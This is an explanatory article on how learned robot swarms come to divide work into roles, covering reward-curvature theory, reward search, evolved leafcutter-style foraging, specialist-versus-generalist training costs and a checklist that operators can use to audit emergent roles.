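# Emergent division of labour in learned robot swarms and how operators audit it

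## Predicting from the reward whether roles will form

A robot swarm is a team of robots that each act on what they can sense around them, with nothing directing them centrally. Each robot runs a controller, also known as a policy, which is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. In a learned swarm, training produces this rule. The controller is often a neural network, and its weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

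Learned swarms sometimes divide a job among the robots although nobody programmed them to. For example, some robots may drop goods down a slope while others collect them at the bottom. A role is a stable pattern of work that one robot does while others do something else, and it is emergent if it arises without anyone assigning it. The swarm's operator, meaning the person or organisation that runs it, may need to know which roles have formed and whether they are acceptable. An auditor checks this, using evidence that other people can re-examine.

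Before a swarm is trained, an auditor can learn something about it by reading the reward function, the formula that turns the robots' behaviour into the score that training is meant to increase. Under some formulas, but not others, a team whose robots do different jobs can score higher than any team whose robots all act alike. In *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025) worked out which formulas have this property for teams of equally capable robots that all receive the same team score. Applying their test to a new reward mostly takes pencil and paper, so it is a sensible place to start.

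### Efforts, scores and the heterogeneity gain

Take N robots and M tasks, and write r_ij for the effort that robot i puts into task j. Effort here means whatever the environment counts as a contribution: time, closeness to a goal, kilos of ore delivered. Each robot has a budget of 1 to spread over the tasks. Put the efforts in a grid A with a row for each robot and a column for each task, and call the jth column a_j. The team's reward then comes from two steps of arithmetic:

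R(A) = U(T_1(a_1), …, T_M(a_M))

The inner operator T_j takes every robot's effort on task j and returns a score for that task. The outer operator U takes the M task scores and returns the reward. Addition is the most familiar choice for both. The inner operator is a max when a task needs only one competent robot, since a second robot adds nothing, and the outer operator is a min when the mission is only as good as its worst-served task. The theory requires that swapping two robots or two tasks leaves the result unchanged, and that extra effort never lowers it.

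The heterogeneity gain is ΔR = R_het − R_hom. R_hom is the best reward a team can earn when all its robots have the same row in the grid, for instance when each spends three quarters of its effort on one task and a quarter on another. R_het is the best reward without that restriction. The gain cannot be negative, because the unrestricted team can also choose identical rows. The gain depends on what the robots do, regardless of whether they run one controller or several.

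The smallest useful example has two robots guarding two rooms. A room's score is the larger of the two robots' efforts there (inner max), and the reward is the lower of the two room scores (outer min). If both robots spend a share c of their effort on the first room and 1 − c on the second, the rooms score c and 1 − c. The lower score is highest when c = 0.5, so identical robots can reach a reward of at most 0.5. If each robot instead guards a different room full time, both rooms score 1 and the reward is 1, a gain of 0.5.

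If the reward instead scores each room by the robots' average effort, the two averages always add up to 1, so the worse room can never score above 0.5. Identical robots that can divide their effort already reach 0.5 by splitting it evenly, so the gain is zero. If each robot has to pick a single room, two identical robots pick the same one and leave the other at zero, while a split team scores 0.5 in both, so the gain is again 0.5 under the same formula.

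### Why curvature decides it

To generalize from this case, we need a way to compare how concentrated effort on a task is, and majorization provides one. A list of efforts x majorizes another list y, written x ≻ y, when both have the same total and, for every k, the k largest entries of x add up to at least as much as the k largest entries of y. So (1, 0, 0) majorizes (0.5, 0.5, 0), which in turn majorizes (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A symmetric function f is Schur-convex if f(x) ≥ f(y) whenever x ≻ y, and Schur-concave if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≻ y. It is strictly Schur-convex or Schur-concave if the inequality is strict whenever x ≻ y and the two lists are not reorderings of each other.

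With a Schur-convex inner operator, one robot doing a task fully scores at least as much as several robots each doing part of it. With a Schur-concave one, many partial contributions score at least as much as a few full ones. Many rewards have the form g(r_1j) + … + g(r_Nj), and for these it is enough to check g. A convex g, such as the square, makes the sum Schur-convex, and a concave g, such as the square root, makes it Schur-concave. A plain sum is both, since it depends only on the total.

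With these definitions Amir and colleagues prove three results for divisible effort.

If every inner operator is strictly Schur-convex and the outer operator strictly increases with each task score, the gain is positive unless every best uniform plan puts the whole team on one task. The proof redistributes the robots' effort without changing the total for each task. For example, suppose four robots each give half their effort to each of two tasks, so that each task receives a total of 2. If two robots instead work full time on each task, the totals stay the same, but the effort in each column of the grid comes from fewer robots, which raises each task score and therefore the reward. When the totals are not whole numbers, the last few robots cover the remainders. The exception is needed because there is nothing to redistribute when the whole team is already on one task.

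The exception arises easily, for example with two robots, two tasks, inner operators that sum the squares of the efforts, and an outer operator that adds the results. Both robots on one task score 2, and one robot on each also scores 2, so the gain is zero despite the convex inner operator. If the outer operator is instead a sum of square roots, every uniform plan scores √2, about 1.41, while specialists score 2. A strictly concave outer sum of this kind removes the exception because half a team on each of two tasks then scores higher than a full team on one.

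When every inner operator is Schur-concave, the gain is zero for any outer operator. In any plan, replacing each robot's effort on a task with the team's average effort on that task gives every robot the same allocation, stays within budget, and lowers no task score. A uniform team can therefore match the best team of specialists.

The outer operator is harder to analyse, because shifting effort between tasks usually changes the total of the task scores, and majorization only compares lists with equal totals. Amir and colleagues therefore treat the special case in which the task scores always add up to a constant C and a task that nobody works on scores zero. If the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex in this case, the gain is zero. Such an operator is highest at the most lopsided list possible, (C, 0, …, 0), which a team can produce with a uniform plan by putting all its effort into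 one task.

The guard-room case falls outside all of this. Min does not strictly rise with each score, since improving the better-guarded room changes nothing, and max is only weakly Schur-convex. For min, mean and max the gains come from direct calculation:

| Outer operator | Effort | Inner min | Inner mean | Inner max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min | divisible | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| min | all-or-nothing | 0 | ⌊N/M⌋/N | 1 if N ≥ M, else 0 |
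| mean | divisible | 0 | 0 | (M − 1)/M |
| mean | all-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | (min(M, N) − 1)/M |
| max | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The notation ⌊N/M⌋ means N/M rounded down. The entries (M − 1)/M hold only if there are at least as many robots as tasks. With fewer robots, specialists cannot cover every task and the gain shrinks. All-or-nothing effort matters most under an outer min, where identical robots all choose the same task and every other task scores zero.

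A zero in this table means that roles do not raise the best reachable reward, but they may still form. When the inner and outer operators are both means, every plan that uses the full budget earns 1/M, so training can converge on any of them, including specialised ones. The reward discourages specialisation only when uneven effort earns less, as with a strictly concave inner operator.

### How well trained teams match the prediction

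To test the theory, Amir and colleagues trained pairs of teams in simulation with multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several agents together by trial and error). All robots in one team shared network weights, while each robot in the other had its own. The measured gain is the return of the team with separate weights minus the return of the team with shared weights.

The simplest test was a matrix game in which four robots, with nothing to observe, each chose once how much effort to put into each of four tasks, and the formula determined the reward. In Multi-goal-capture, robots moved on a plane to reach goals, and their effort was computed from relative distance. With two goals, a robot at one of them counted as fully committed to it, and a robot at the midpoint counted as half committed to each. In 2v2 Tag, two chasers pursued two escapers and the reward came only with captures,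 which made effort all-or-nothing. In Football, two learners faced a scripted defender, and the two tasks were attending to the ball and attending to the opponent.

| Test | Outer min, inner max | Outer mean, inner max | Outer min, inner mean | Other pairs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, divisible | 0.69 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| Matrix game, all-or-nothing | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
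| Multi-goal-capture | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.09 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | −0.08 to 0.00 |
| 2v2 Tag | 3.47 ± 0.23 | 0.36 ± 1.44 | 1.68 ± 0.24 | −0.30 to 0.00 |
| Football | 1.76 ± 0.72 | 1.18 ± 0.11 | untested | −0.08 and 0.01 |

The ± figures are standard deviations over nine training runs, or six for Football. Reward scales differ between games, so rewards cannot be compared across rows.

In the all-or-nothing matrix game, the results match the theory exactly. With divisible effort, the theory predicts 0.75 for both positive cells, and the teams reached most of that value. The movement games agree with the theory about which rewards favour roles, but the size of the gain differs. In Multi-goal-capture with two goals, the theoretical gain is 0.5 and the measured gain was 0.21. Amir and colleagues count a result of 0.36 in Tag as a small positive gain, but with a spread of 1.44 across nine runs it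 is indistinguishable from zero.

The football row is the most encouraging for anyone with a messy real reward, because the prediction held even though the two-operator formula was only one term of the reward. The others were ordinary shaping terms for moving the ball towards the goal and keeping the defender off it. This was one game with two learners, so it justifies trying the method on part of a reward but doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

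Several measured gains are negative, which the theory rules out for teams that plan perfectly. Robots with separate weights must each learn that they should all do the same thing, and they may not manage it within a fixed amount of training. In an all-or-nothing matrix game with eight robots and eight tasks, an outer max and inner min give a reward only if every robot picks the same task. The separate networks scored 0.75 below the shared one in this game. The loss from separate networks under an unsuitable reward can also exceed the gain under a suitable one. In a larger Tag game, with eight chasers and three escapers, the outer-min, inner-max reward gave a gain of 1.24 ± 0.62, while the worst of the control rewards gave −3.71 ± 2.49.

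### Searching for rewards that favour roles

Where nobody can write the reward as two neat operators, a search can stand in for the algebra. Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), also from Amir and colleagues, starts with a simulated environment that has adjustable parameters θ. It runs a shared-weight team and a separate-weight team in that environment, subtracts their returns, and then changes θ in whichever direction widens the difference:

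θ ← θ + α ∇_θ [G(π_het) − G(π_hom)]

Here G is a team's return, π_het and π_hom are the two teams' policies, and α is the step size. The teams keep training while the environment changes. The simulator is differentiable, so the gradient is computed by backpropagating through the whole run. This lengthened a training iteration from roughly 15 seconds to 20. Reversing the sign makes the search look for rewards under which teams lose no return by being uniform, which would interest an operator who wants to limit roles.

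Amir and colleagues ran HetGPS on Multi-goal-capture with operators that have an adjustable parameter. One was the softmax average, which weights each effort r by e^(t·r). At t = 0 it is the ordinary mean, at large positive t it approaches max, and at large negative t it approaches min. With N robots and N tasks, a positive inner t and a zero or negative outer t, the gain is at least e^t/(e^t + N − 1) − 1/N, where t is the inner value. For four robots, this lower bound is 0.23 at t = 1 and 0.73 at t = 5. The maximum gain is 0.75, so most of it is available well before the inner operator becomes a true max.

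The search turned the inner dial towards max and the outer dial towards min, as the theory predicts. Even from the worst possible start, with the inner dial at −5 and the outer at 5, the dials averaged about 23 and −17 over three runs after 100 million frames. A second family of formulas, sums of powers of the efforts, also ended with a convex inner and a concave outer operator. This is good evidence that the theory holds for moving robots as well as one-shot games. It is weaker evidence about rewards of a different form, because HetGPS only searched among formulas of the kind the theory already covers. The method is also not guaranteed to converge, and without a differentiable simulator it needs slower search methods that Amir and colleagues have not tried with it.

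The softmax average, if used as a real reward, can break the theory's rule that extra effort should not lower the score. At t = 5, one robot working fully on a task scores 0.993, but if a second robot adds half its effort, the score drops to 0.962.

### What the robots can sense

In the theorems so far, "homogeneous" means that all robots act alike, but in the experiments it means that they share weights. Robots that share weights can still do different jobs if they observe different things, because their shared controller maps observations to actions.

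Amir and colleagues showed the effect in Multi-goal-capture under the outer-min, inner-max reward. They gave the robots a sensor for nearby teammates and widened its range in steps from 0 to 0.35. As the range grew, the measured gain shrank, because robots with shared weights could now sense each other and head for different goals. The reward favoured a split just as much as before, but separate networks no longer had an advantage. An auditor who trains both kinds of team and finds no difference in return would therefore be wrong to conclude that the robots all behave alike, since they may have taken on different roles.

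Roles that depend on observations also become less reliable when sensors are noisy. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Reinforcement Learning*, placed two identical robots at opposite ends of a corridor wide enough for only one, with a pair of recesses in the middle, so one robot had to give way. A shared controller learned to use positions and velocities to decide which robot should yield, but it needed about 300 training iterations, compared with 20 for separate controllers. In simulation, both finished every run within 15 seconds. On real wheeled robots, the shared controller finished only five of ten runs within a minute, because noisy velocity readings made the robots keep switching the yielding role near the recesses. The separate controllers did as well on the real robots as in simulation.

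### What the reward's shape leaves open

An auditor cannot use the formula to predict which robot will take which role. It treats robots as interchangeable, so swapping two specialists does not change the score. Each robot's role depends instead on starting positions, sensor readings or chance events during training.

A positive gain from roles also doesn't show that training will produce them. In an example from *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022), ten robots earn 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c, and nothing otherwise. Roles bring a small gain, but small changes away from "everyone chooses a" reduce the reward, so a learner that improves by small steps will stay there. Whether roles form therefore depends on the size of the gain as well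 as its sign.

The same work also covers chance, which the curvature theory leaves out. Suppose two identical taxis have two groups to drive, one home and one to work. They earn 2 if they split the trips and 1 if both take the same one. A fixed uniform plan earns 1. If each taxi tosses a fair coin, they split the trips half the time and average 1.5, the best any shared strategy can do here. Coin-tossing robots thus collect part of the heterogeneity gain without stable roles, and an operator who sees logs from a single moment could easily mistake them for specialists. Emmons and colleagues prove that once small shared changes cannot improve a shared strategy, changing one robot alone cannot improve it either, so at least two have to change. In the taxi game this balance is easily upset, because as soon as one taxi favours one trip, the other does strictly better by taking the other trip. Between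 36% and 60% of the paper's randomly generated games, depending on their size, had a best shared strategy that relied on chance in this way.

The largest gap concerns dynamics, meaning how actions change the world and where robots get in each other's way. Amir and colleagues list this as an open question, and there is direct evidence that it matters. In *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability*, Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents in 3,200 versions of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a reward for delivering soup. The versions differed in their recipes, floor plans and numbers of pots and other workstations. In about 75% of them, the cooks in the best-performing pair mostly specialised; for example, one fetched ingredients and the other served. In the rest, both cooks did a similar mix of everything. Since the goal was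 always to deliver soup, the shape of the reward cannot explain this difference.

The predictor is based on Amdahl's law from parallel computing. Two generalists speed up the whole job by a factor of 1/Σ(f_i/s_i), where f_i is the fraction of time that subtask i takes and s_i is the speed-up from adding a second agent to it. The value of s_i is 2 if there is room and equipment for both agents and 1 if there is not. If half of the cooking time depends on a single pot, for example, the overall speed-up is 1/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 1.33 instead of 2. When the speed-up is lower, generalists gain less from working in parallel, so specialists should be more likely to appear. Across the full set of kitchens, the predictor classified teams as specialists or generalists with 74% accuracy. Its accuracy was 90.9% in a controlled set of small kitchens measuring five squares by five, though the precision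 figures are consistent with a test set of only eleven cases, ten of them classified correctly.

Mieczkowski and colleagues also found a bias towards specialists that can't be predicted from the reward. As the number of possible situations grew, training increasingly produced specialists even where generalists would have been faster, presumably because a narrow job is easier to learn. Team size, training budget and even a sloping floor can also affect whether roles form.

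Control theory partly answers the question for problems that unfold over time. Sanjari and Yüksel (2019), in *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit*, prove that such a problem has an optimal solution in which every team member follows the same policy, provided the members are interchangeable and the cost is convex. *Decentralized Exchangeable Stochastic Dynamic Teams in Continuous-time* (2024) extends this result to continuous time. It uses the same argument that settles the concave case above, which is that averaging a plan over all permutations of the members gives a plan that does at least as well. Convexity of the cost in the whole team's policy is a strong assumption for a robot problem with collisions and doorways. Members that follow the same policy can also behave differently once they observe different things.

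Identical hardware does not guarantee that robots are interchangeable, so this needs checking. Wang and Lawry (2026) give a formal test in *On Symmetry for Characterizing Agent Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Systems*. The test relabels the robots, along with the matching states, actions and observations, and checks whether the value of every possible decentralised policy is relabelled in the same way. Robots that can trade places under a relabelling that passes this test belong to the same structural type. Robots that share a reward can still be of different types. In practice, it is enough to confirm that the relabelling preserves the movement rules, the sensing and the reward separately, but robots that fail this simpler check may still be interchangeable.

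### Reading a real reward function

In the team version of Colonel Blotto, several commanders spread troops over battlefields against a fixed opponent, and the team wins a field if its combined force there exceeds the enemy's. Amir and colleagues find a gain of zero for this reward because only the total on each field matters. One commander sending twenty troops has the same effect as two sending ten each. If troops under different commanders fought badly together, the inner operator would become convex and specialising would increase the reward.

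In level-based foraging, robots on a grid collect items, and an item of level L needs L robots standing on its cell. As before, only the total effort matters, but a robot can stand on only one cell at a time, so its effort is all-or-nothing. A uniform team therefore collects one item per step, while a divided team collects several. For example, six robots facing three items of level 2 earn 6 in a step if they split into pairs and 2 if they all move together.

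For a swarm in the field, the reading can follow these steps.

1. Check that the robots are interchangeable in the simulator or the arena: same abilities, same sensing, same chances of each starting position. Where they are not, expect roles to follow the differences, whatever the reward looks like.
2. Write down the tasks, what counts as effort on each, and the period over which the reward measures it. A robot that can do only one thing at a time still has divisible effort if the reward looks at totals for a whole shift, because it can change jobs halfway.
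3. Compare one robot giving full effort to a task with two robots giving half each. If the task score is higher for the single robot, the inner operator leans convex and roles may pay. If it is lower, they do not. If it is the same, only the total counts and the answer depends on whether effort is divisible.
4. Ask whether an extra point on the weakest task is worth more than an extra point on the strongest. A yes points to a concave outer operator, which favours covering everything.
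5. Work out R_hom and R_het by hand for two robots and two tasks, then for the real numbers if possible. Compare the gain with the ordinary variation in reward between training runs.
6. List the bottlenecks in the workspace and what each robot can sense about the others. Narrow passages and scarce stations favour specialists, and good sensing lets one shared controller produce them.
7. Put the prediction in writing before training starts, including which tasks should end up with different robots, so that the logs can contradict it.

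## Roles among robots that run the same controller

Robots in a swarm may divide the work even when they all run the same controller. An auditor then has only one program to read, but cannot tell from it which robot will do which job. The best-documented example comes from a simulated arena modelled on leafcutter ants, in which researchers use artificial evolution. This method scores a population of candidate controllers, keeps and varies the better ones, and repeats the process for many generations.

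### The leafcutter arena

Leafcutter ants that harvest trees often split the work between two groups. Ants in the tree cut leaves and drop the pieces to the ground, and other ants carry them to the nest. Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms*, recreated this situation for small wheeled robots in a simulated corridor 1.75 m wide and 9.75 m long. The nest is at one end, followed by the cache, a strip where fallen items come to rest. A slope of about 8 degrees then leads up to the source, which always holds five items. A distant light in the direction of the source lets the robots tell which way they are heading.

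A robot can work here in three ways. A dropper stays at the top, taking items from the source and releasing them onto the slope. A collector stays at the bottom and carries items from the cache to the nest. A generalist climbs to the source and carries an item all the way to the nest, but it will take one from the cache if it finds one on the way out.

Ferrante and colleagues first wrote these three strategies by hand, permanently assigned one to each robot, and tested every possible mix in a team of four. In the sloped arena, two droppers and two collectors did best, delivering 144 items in 5,000 simulated seconds. In a flat arena of the same size, four generalists did best, with 120 items. Since the score was a plain count of deliveries in both arenas, the difference must come from the terrain rather than the curvature of the reward.

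Biologists have two explanations for why terrain matters, and both fit. One is switching costs, the time a worker loses in moving between workplaces. A robot needs about 7 seconds to cross a metre of flat floor but at least 67 to climb a metre of slope. A generalist makes that climb for every item it fetches from the source, whereas a dropper makes it once and a collector never does. The other explanation is economic transport, in which some feature of the environment moves items more efficiently than a worker could. An item released on the slope slides down at a metre per second, several times faster than any robot can drive. On flat ground a dropped item stays where it is and a robot has to find it again, so splitting the job only adds work.

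The slope provides both advantages at once, so these experiments can't show which matters more. Testing a slope that is slow to climb but too rough for items to slide down would help separate them.

### Evolution without ready-made strategies

Ferrante and colleagues then removed the three strategies. The robots could now drive towards the light, drive away from it or wander at random, and could pick up and drop items. They could sense which of the four areas they were in and whether they were carrying anything. Evolution combined these behaviours, actions and sensor readings into rules. Each rule listed some conditions, the behaviours during which it applied, and an action that followed with a certain probability. All four robots in a team received the same rules, and the team scored by the number of items that reached the nest, with no points for dropping, collecting or sharing in themselves.

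The researchers ran this process 22 times, each time for 2,000 generations with 100 candidate teams. In 13 runs, the final controller produced teams in which most items were handled by more than one robot. For the eight best controllers, the share was 92%. When the researchers repeated the experiment in a flat arena, no run produced task partitioning, the kind of division of labour in which one robot's output is the next robot's input. In one run in the sloped arena that they followed closely, the robots were generalists after 500 generations and began to split the work over the next 500. No run that reached a high level of partitioning later went back to generalist foraging.

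The best evolved controller delivered 135 items, against 144 for the hand-written mix of two droppers and two collectors. Ferrante and colleagues report no significant difference, but their test statistic was 2.01, just below the significance threshold of about 2.02. The evolved team's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 14 items against 4.

Several runs went badly. Some got stuck on generalist foraging because small changes to the rules brought no improvement, though a very different set of rules would have scored higher. Others produced robots that drove poorly, whether or not they shared the work. In two runs the robots passed nearly every item between them but delivered little, because they kept dropping and picking up items all over the arena. So a high share of items handled by several robots is weak evidence of useful roles on its own.

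The hand-written strategies had no such traps, because small changes in the numbers of droppers, collectors and generalists led steadily to the best team from any starting mix. Ferrante and colleagues conclude that roles evolve more easily when the skills for each subtask already exist. An operator whose robots come with a library of finished skills therefore has reason to expect roles, provided that dividing the work improves results at the site.

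The rules also worked in larger teams. One controller, evolved in a team of four robots, delivered 103 items with four robots and 457 with twenty. Across the eight best controllers, five times as many robots delivered 4.4 times as much on average, so each robot's output fell by about an eighth. However, the researchers enlarged the arena in proportion to the team, so the robots were no more crowded. Operators can therefore learn little from this test about adding sixteen robots to a site built for four.

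### How identical rules produce the split

The evolved rules never mention a dropper or a collector. The split develops during the run, roughly as follows.

1. At the start the cache is empty. Every robot drives towards the light, meets nothing on the way and climbs to the source, so all four begin at the top.
2. A robot at the source picks up an item, releases it on the slope and goes back for another. The item slides into the cache.
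3. From time to time a robot heads downhill instead, because one of its rules fires with a certain probability. Each robot draws its own random numbers, so they rarely all come down together.
4. After reaching the bottom, the robot sooner or later drives towards the light again. If it meets an item in the cache, it takes it to the nest and sets out once more. While the cache is well stocked this keeps happening, and the robot works as a collector.
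5. When it drives through the cache without meeting an item, it carries on up the slope and works as a dropper again.

A typical run had two droppers and two collectors after 500 to 1,000 seconds. The size of the cache keeps the two roles in balance. Suppose each dropper releases two items a minute and each collector delivers two. With three droppers and one collector, the cache gains four items a minute, so the next robot to come down is likely to find an item and stay. With one dropper and three collectors, the cache loses four items a minute until a robot finds nothing and climbs. Only an even split holds the cache steady. If collecting took twice as long, it would take two collectors for every dropper.

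Biologists call this stigmergy, meaning that workers coordinate through the traces they leave in their surroundings, without signalling to each other. Many models of ant colonies use response thresholds, in which a worker takes up a task once the need for it passes a certain level. An auditor could look for such a threshold in a robot's code. Ferrante and colleagues gave their robots memory variables that could have supported one, and three of the eight best controllers used the memory, but none developed a threshold. The information that decides a robot's job is the number of items lying in the cache on the arena floor, so an auditor won't find it inside the robot.

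The roles are also temporary. Because any dropper may come down and any collector may miss, a robot can change jobs while the team stays divided between the two. Four robots could look like two specialist droppers and two specialist collectors in a few minutes of logs, even if all four did both jobs over the full day.

### When specialists are worth training

Two droppers and two collectors form the best hand-written team, but when Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues (2026) trained a dropper and a collector separately, the pairs did worse than pairs of generalists. Their March paper, *On the Cost of Evolving Task Specialization in Multi-Robot Systems*, used two simulated TurtleBots, a common type of wheeled research robot. Each robot was controlled by a small neural network instead of hand-written rules, and an evolutionary process adjusted the network's weights.

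The specialists had looked promising when tested alone. In one-minute trials, the best droppers moved four objects on average and the best collectors 4.7, while the best generalists delivered five in four minutes. Leopardi and colleagues attribute the poor result to the two jobs depending on each other. If either robot performs badly, the whole team does, whereas each generalist can deliver objects regardless of its partner. A split team must also find and grasp every object twice. Because each controller had evolved alone in its own part of the arena, a robot that strayed from that part received sensor readings it had never encountered in training.

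In this experiment, testing the two jobs separately would not have shown an auditor how differently two of the collectors performed in a team. The two had scored equally well alone, but when the researchers paired each of them with the same dropper, one pair was the best of the specialist teams and the other was the worst. The better collector swept the whole cache, while the other circled on one side of it and missed objects that came to rest elsewhere.

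The experiment was small, with three training runs for each behaviour. Every controller was trained for 100 generations, but the generalists' trials lasted four times as long as the droppers' and collectors', so a dropper and a collector together got half the simulated time of a generalist.

*The Evaluation Cost of Task Specialization in Evolutionary Multi-Robot Systems* (Leopardi, Hamann and colleagues, June 2026) extended the training to as many as 5,000 generations and varied the team from two robots to eight. The robots now pushed objects instead of carrying them. With a budget of 1,000 generations, a generalist controller trained for all 1,000, while a dropper and a collector trained for 500 each. Generalists did at least as well as specialists when the budget was small. Specialists overtook them beyond a certain budget, which fell steeply as the team grew.

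| Robots | Generalists level or ahead up to | Where the specialists' lead was statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 generations | at 2,500, but not at every larger budget |
| 4 | 300 generations | at 500, and at every tested budget from 800 |
| 6 | 100 generations | at the crossing point, but not at every larger budget |
| 8 | 30 generations | from 60 |

The trend is clear, although the individual crossing points are rough because each controller had five training runs. The cause is uncertain. Crowding on the slope may contribute, since the arena stayed the same size and generalists cross the slope constantly. However, output per robot fell by a smaller proportion among generalists, from 4.2 objects in pairs to 3.3 in teams of eight, than among droppers and collectors during their separate training.

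The most relevant result for an auditor came from controllers that were supposed to be generalists. In three of the five generalist runs with eight robots, the robots ended up with an unintended division of labour, although all eight had the same weights. Each robot kept to one area and avoided crossing the slope. Those that started near the source worked as droppers, and those that started near the cache or the nest worked as collectors.

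This split works differently from the one in Ferrante's arena. The networks had no memory and made no random choices, so a robot's surroundings kept it in its role. For example, a robot near the source behaved in ways that kept it there. The number of robots doing each job therefore depended on where they started. An operator who switched on all eight at the bottom of the slope might end up with no droppers, though Leopardi and colleagues did not test this.

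The dependence of roles on starting places may also explain why the split appeared only in the largest teams. The robots started each training trial at random positions. If each robot is equally likely to start at the upper or the lower end, two robots start at the same end in half of trials, leaving one of the jobs undone. All eight robots in a team of eight start at the same end in only one trial in 128. A controller that fixes roles by location would therefore fail often with a pair but rarely with a large team. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require an experiment that varies starting places and team size separately.

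### Why the results are compatible

Differences in training budget account for much of the apparent disagreement among the three studies about whether specialisation helps. In the June experiments, pairs of generalists did at least as well as specialists up to 1,000 generations, and the March experiment stopped at 100. The generations are not strictly comparable, because the robots and simulators differed, but a tenfold gap is large enough to allow for that. Ferrante and colleagues evolved teams of four for 2,000 generations, starting with navigation that already worked.

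Training conditions matter too. The dropper and the collector in the June teams of two also trained alone, so solitary training cannot by itself explain the failure in March. But the June robots started anywhere in the arena and learned to find their way back to work, whereas the March droppers always started at the source.

The studies also address different questions. Leopardi and colleagues divided the task by hand and fixed each robot's role before comparing specialists with generalists, so their comparison shows when such a division is worth the training it requires. Ferrante's 13 runs and the three unplanned splits show that a single controller scored on the team's deliveries can develop a division of labour without being given one. When the division emerges this way, both halves of the work develop together, so a collector that suits only one side of the cache lowers the score from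 the beginning.

### One training run is not enough

Ferrante's 22 runs used the same arena, robots, score and settings, and differed only by chance. Nine of them ended without partitioning, in which most items pass through several robots. At that rate, an auditor who trained such a swarm three times would have about a 7% chance of seeing no partitioning in any run and wrongly ruling it out. More importantly, the finding applies only to the controller tested. If the developer retrains it, even with nothing else changed, the new swarm may organise itself differently, and the auditor has to start again.

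A change in team size calls for the same caution. In June, unplanned roles appeared at eight robots but not at two, four or six. The arena stayed the same size, as a warehouse does when its operator buys more robots. However, those eight robots had trained as a team of eight, so there is less evidence about what happens when an operator copies a finished controller onto extra robots. In March, the generalists trained alone and then worked in pairs in the same arena, but going from one robot to two provides little evidence about larger additions.

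All of these controllers ran only in simulation, with between two and twenty robots. Some of the simulated physics made the tasks easier, since Ferrante's items always slid cleanly to the cache and the March robots gripped objects automatically. Ferrante and colleagues note that other controllers from their simulator have moved to real robots with little or no change, which is encouraging but doesn't show that this one would. The experiments are good evidence that identical controllers can divide work, but a poor basis for predicting how often another swarm will do so.

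### Shared weights on physical robots

Researchers have recently run shared learned controllers on real robots, but none of this work has yet reproduced anything like the leafcutter split. *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes six four-legged robots running the same policy. Each had a forward-facing depth camera and its own destination, and the robots did not communicate. When four of them reached a gap wide enough for one, some slowed or paused while others went through. Robots meeting head-on gave way to the right. Zhang and colleagues had programmed no rules for either behaviour and set no group-level objective. The policy had learned in simulation among many other robots, and policies trained on a single robot coped poorly with crowds.

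A robot that waits at a gap does so for a few seconds and then carries on with the same kind of job as the others. Its waiting is traffic behaviour, like the yielding between Bettini's two robots in the corridor, rather than division of labour, because it settles who goes first and not who does which part of the work.

Longer-lasting roles appear in a puzzle from *World-Task Factorization for Robot Learning* (Sebastián, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2026). Ground robots must pass through a door that stays open only while one of them stands on a pressure plate. One robot holds the plate on the near side while the others cross, and then one of those holds a second plate on the far side to let the first robot through. A flying robot maps the arena. The ground robots share a policy trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning, and they solved the puzzle in all four physical trials. Four is very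 few, so even a policy that fails half the time would have a one in sixteen chance of passing them all.

The roles here were also less spontaneous than the leafcutter ones. Each robot received a reward for every step it spent on the right plate at the right stage, so the designers had already made plate-holding a job. Training determined which robot did it and when to change over.

Sebastián and colleagues gave each robot an identifying number as part of its input and shuffled these numbers at the start of every episode. Auditors should look for this shuffling, because without it a shared network can learn that robot 3 always holds the plate, effectively becoming several controllers in one file. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes simulated agents that share all their weights but each receive an identity label so that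 roles can form.

Patrol robots that share a deterministic policy need a way to be told apart when they meet at one place with the same information. *Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring* (2026) describes an extra input that does this without giving them permanent identities. Similarly, in *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), copies of one language model divide up a software project and differ only in the instructions and messages they have received.

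Claims of emergent roles under shared learning therefore need checks on both the weights and the reward. *Emergence of Roles in Robotic Teams with Model Sharing and Limited Communication* (O'Flynn and Šiljak, 2025) describes a grid simulation that fails both checks if the standard is identical controllers with no encouragement to specialise. One robot learns and passes copies of its network to four teammates, but each copy carries small random changes. The reward also includes bonuses for collecting far from teammates and close to opponents, which the researchers chose in order to encourage different roles.

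## Roles among robots that learn different policies

When robots learn separately, each ends up with its own policy, and these policies can include a division of labour. An auditor can look for it by comparing the policies. But a difference between two policies may mean that the robots do different jobs, or it may only be the result of random variation in training.

### Patient and impatient robots

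*Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* (Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa, 2002) describes simulated robots that search a circular arena for sticks standing in holes. A stick is too long for one robot to pull out, so a robot that finds one lifts it partway and holds on until a second robot pulls it the rest of the way. If no other robot arrives within a certain time, called the gripping time, the robot lets go and resumes its search. Each robot learns only one number, its gripping time, and the robots don't communicate.

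The arena has four sticks. If four robots all wait a long time, each can end up holding a different stick, with none free to help. If they all give up quickly, help rarely comes in time. A mixed team avoids both problems, because the robots that wait longer hold sticks while the others keep moving and find them. With five or six robots, at least one is always free to help, so they can all wait a long time.

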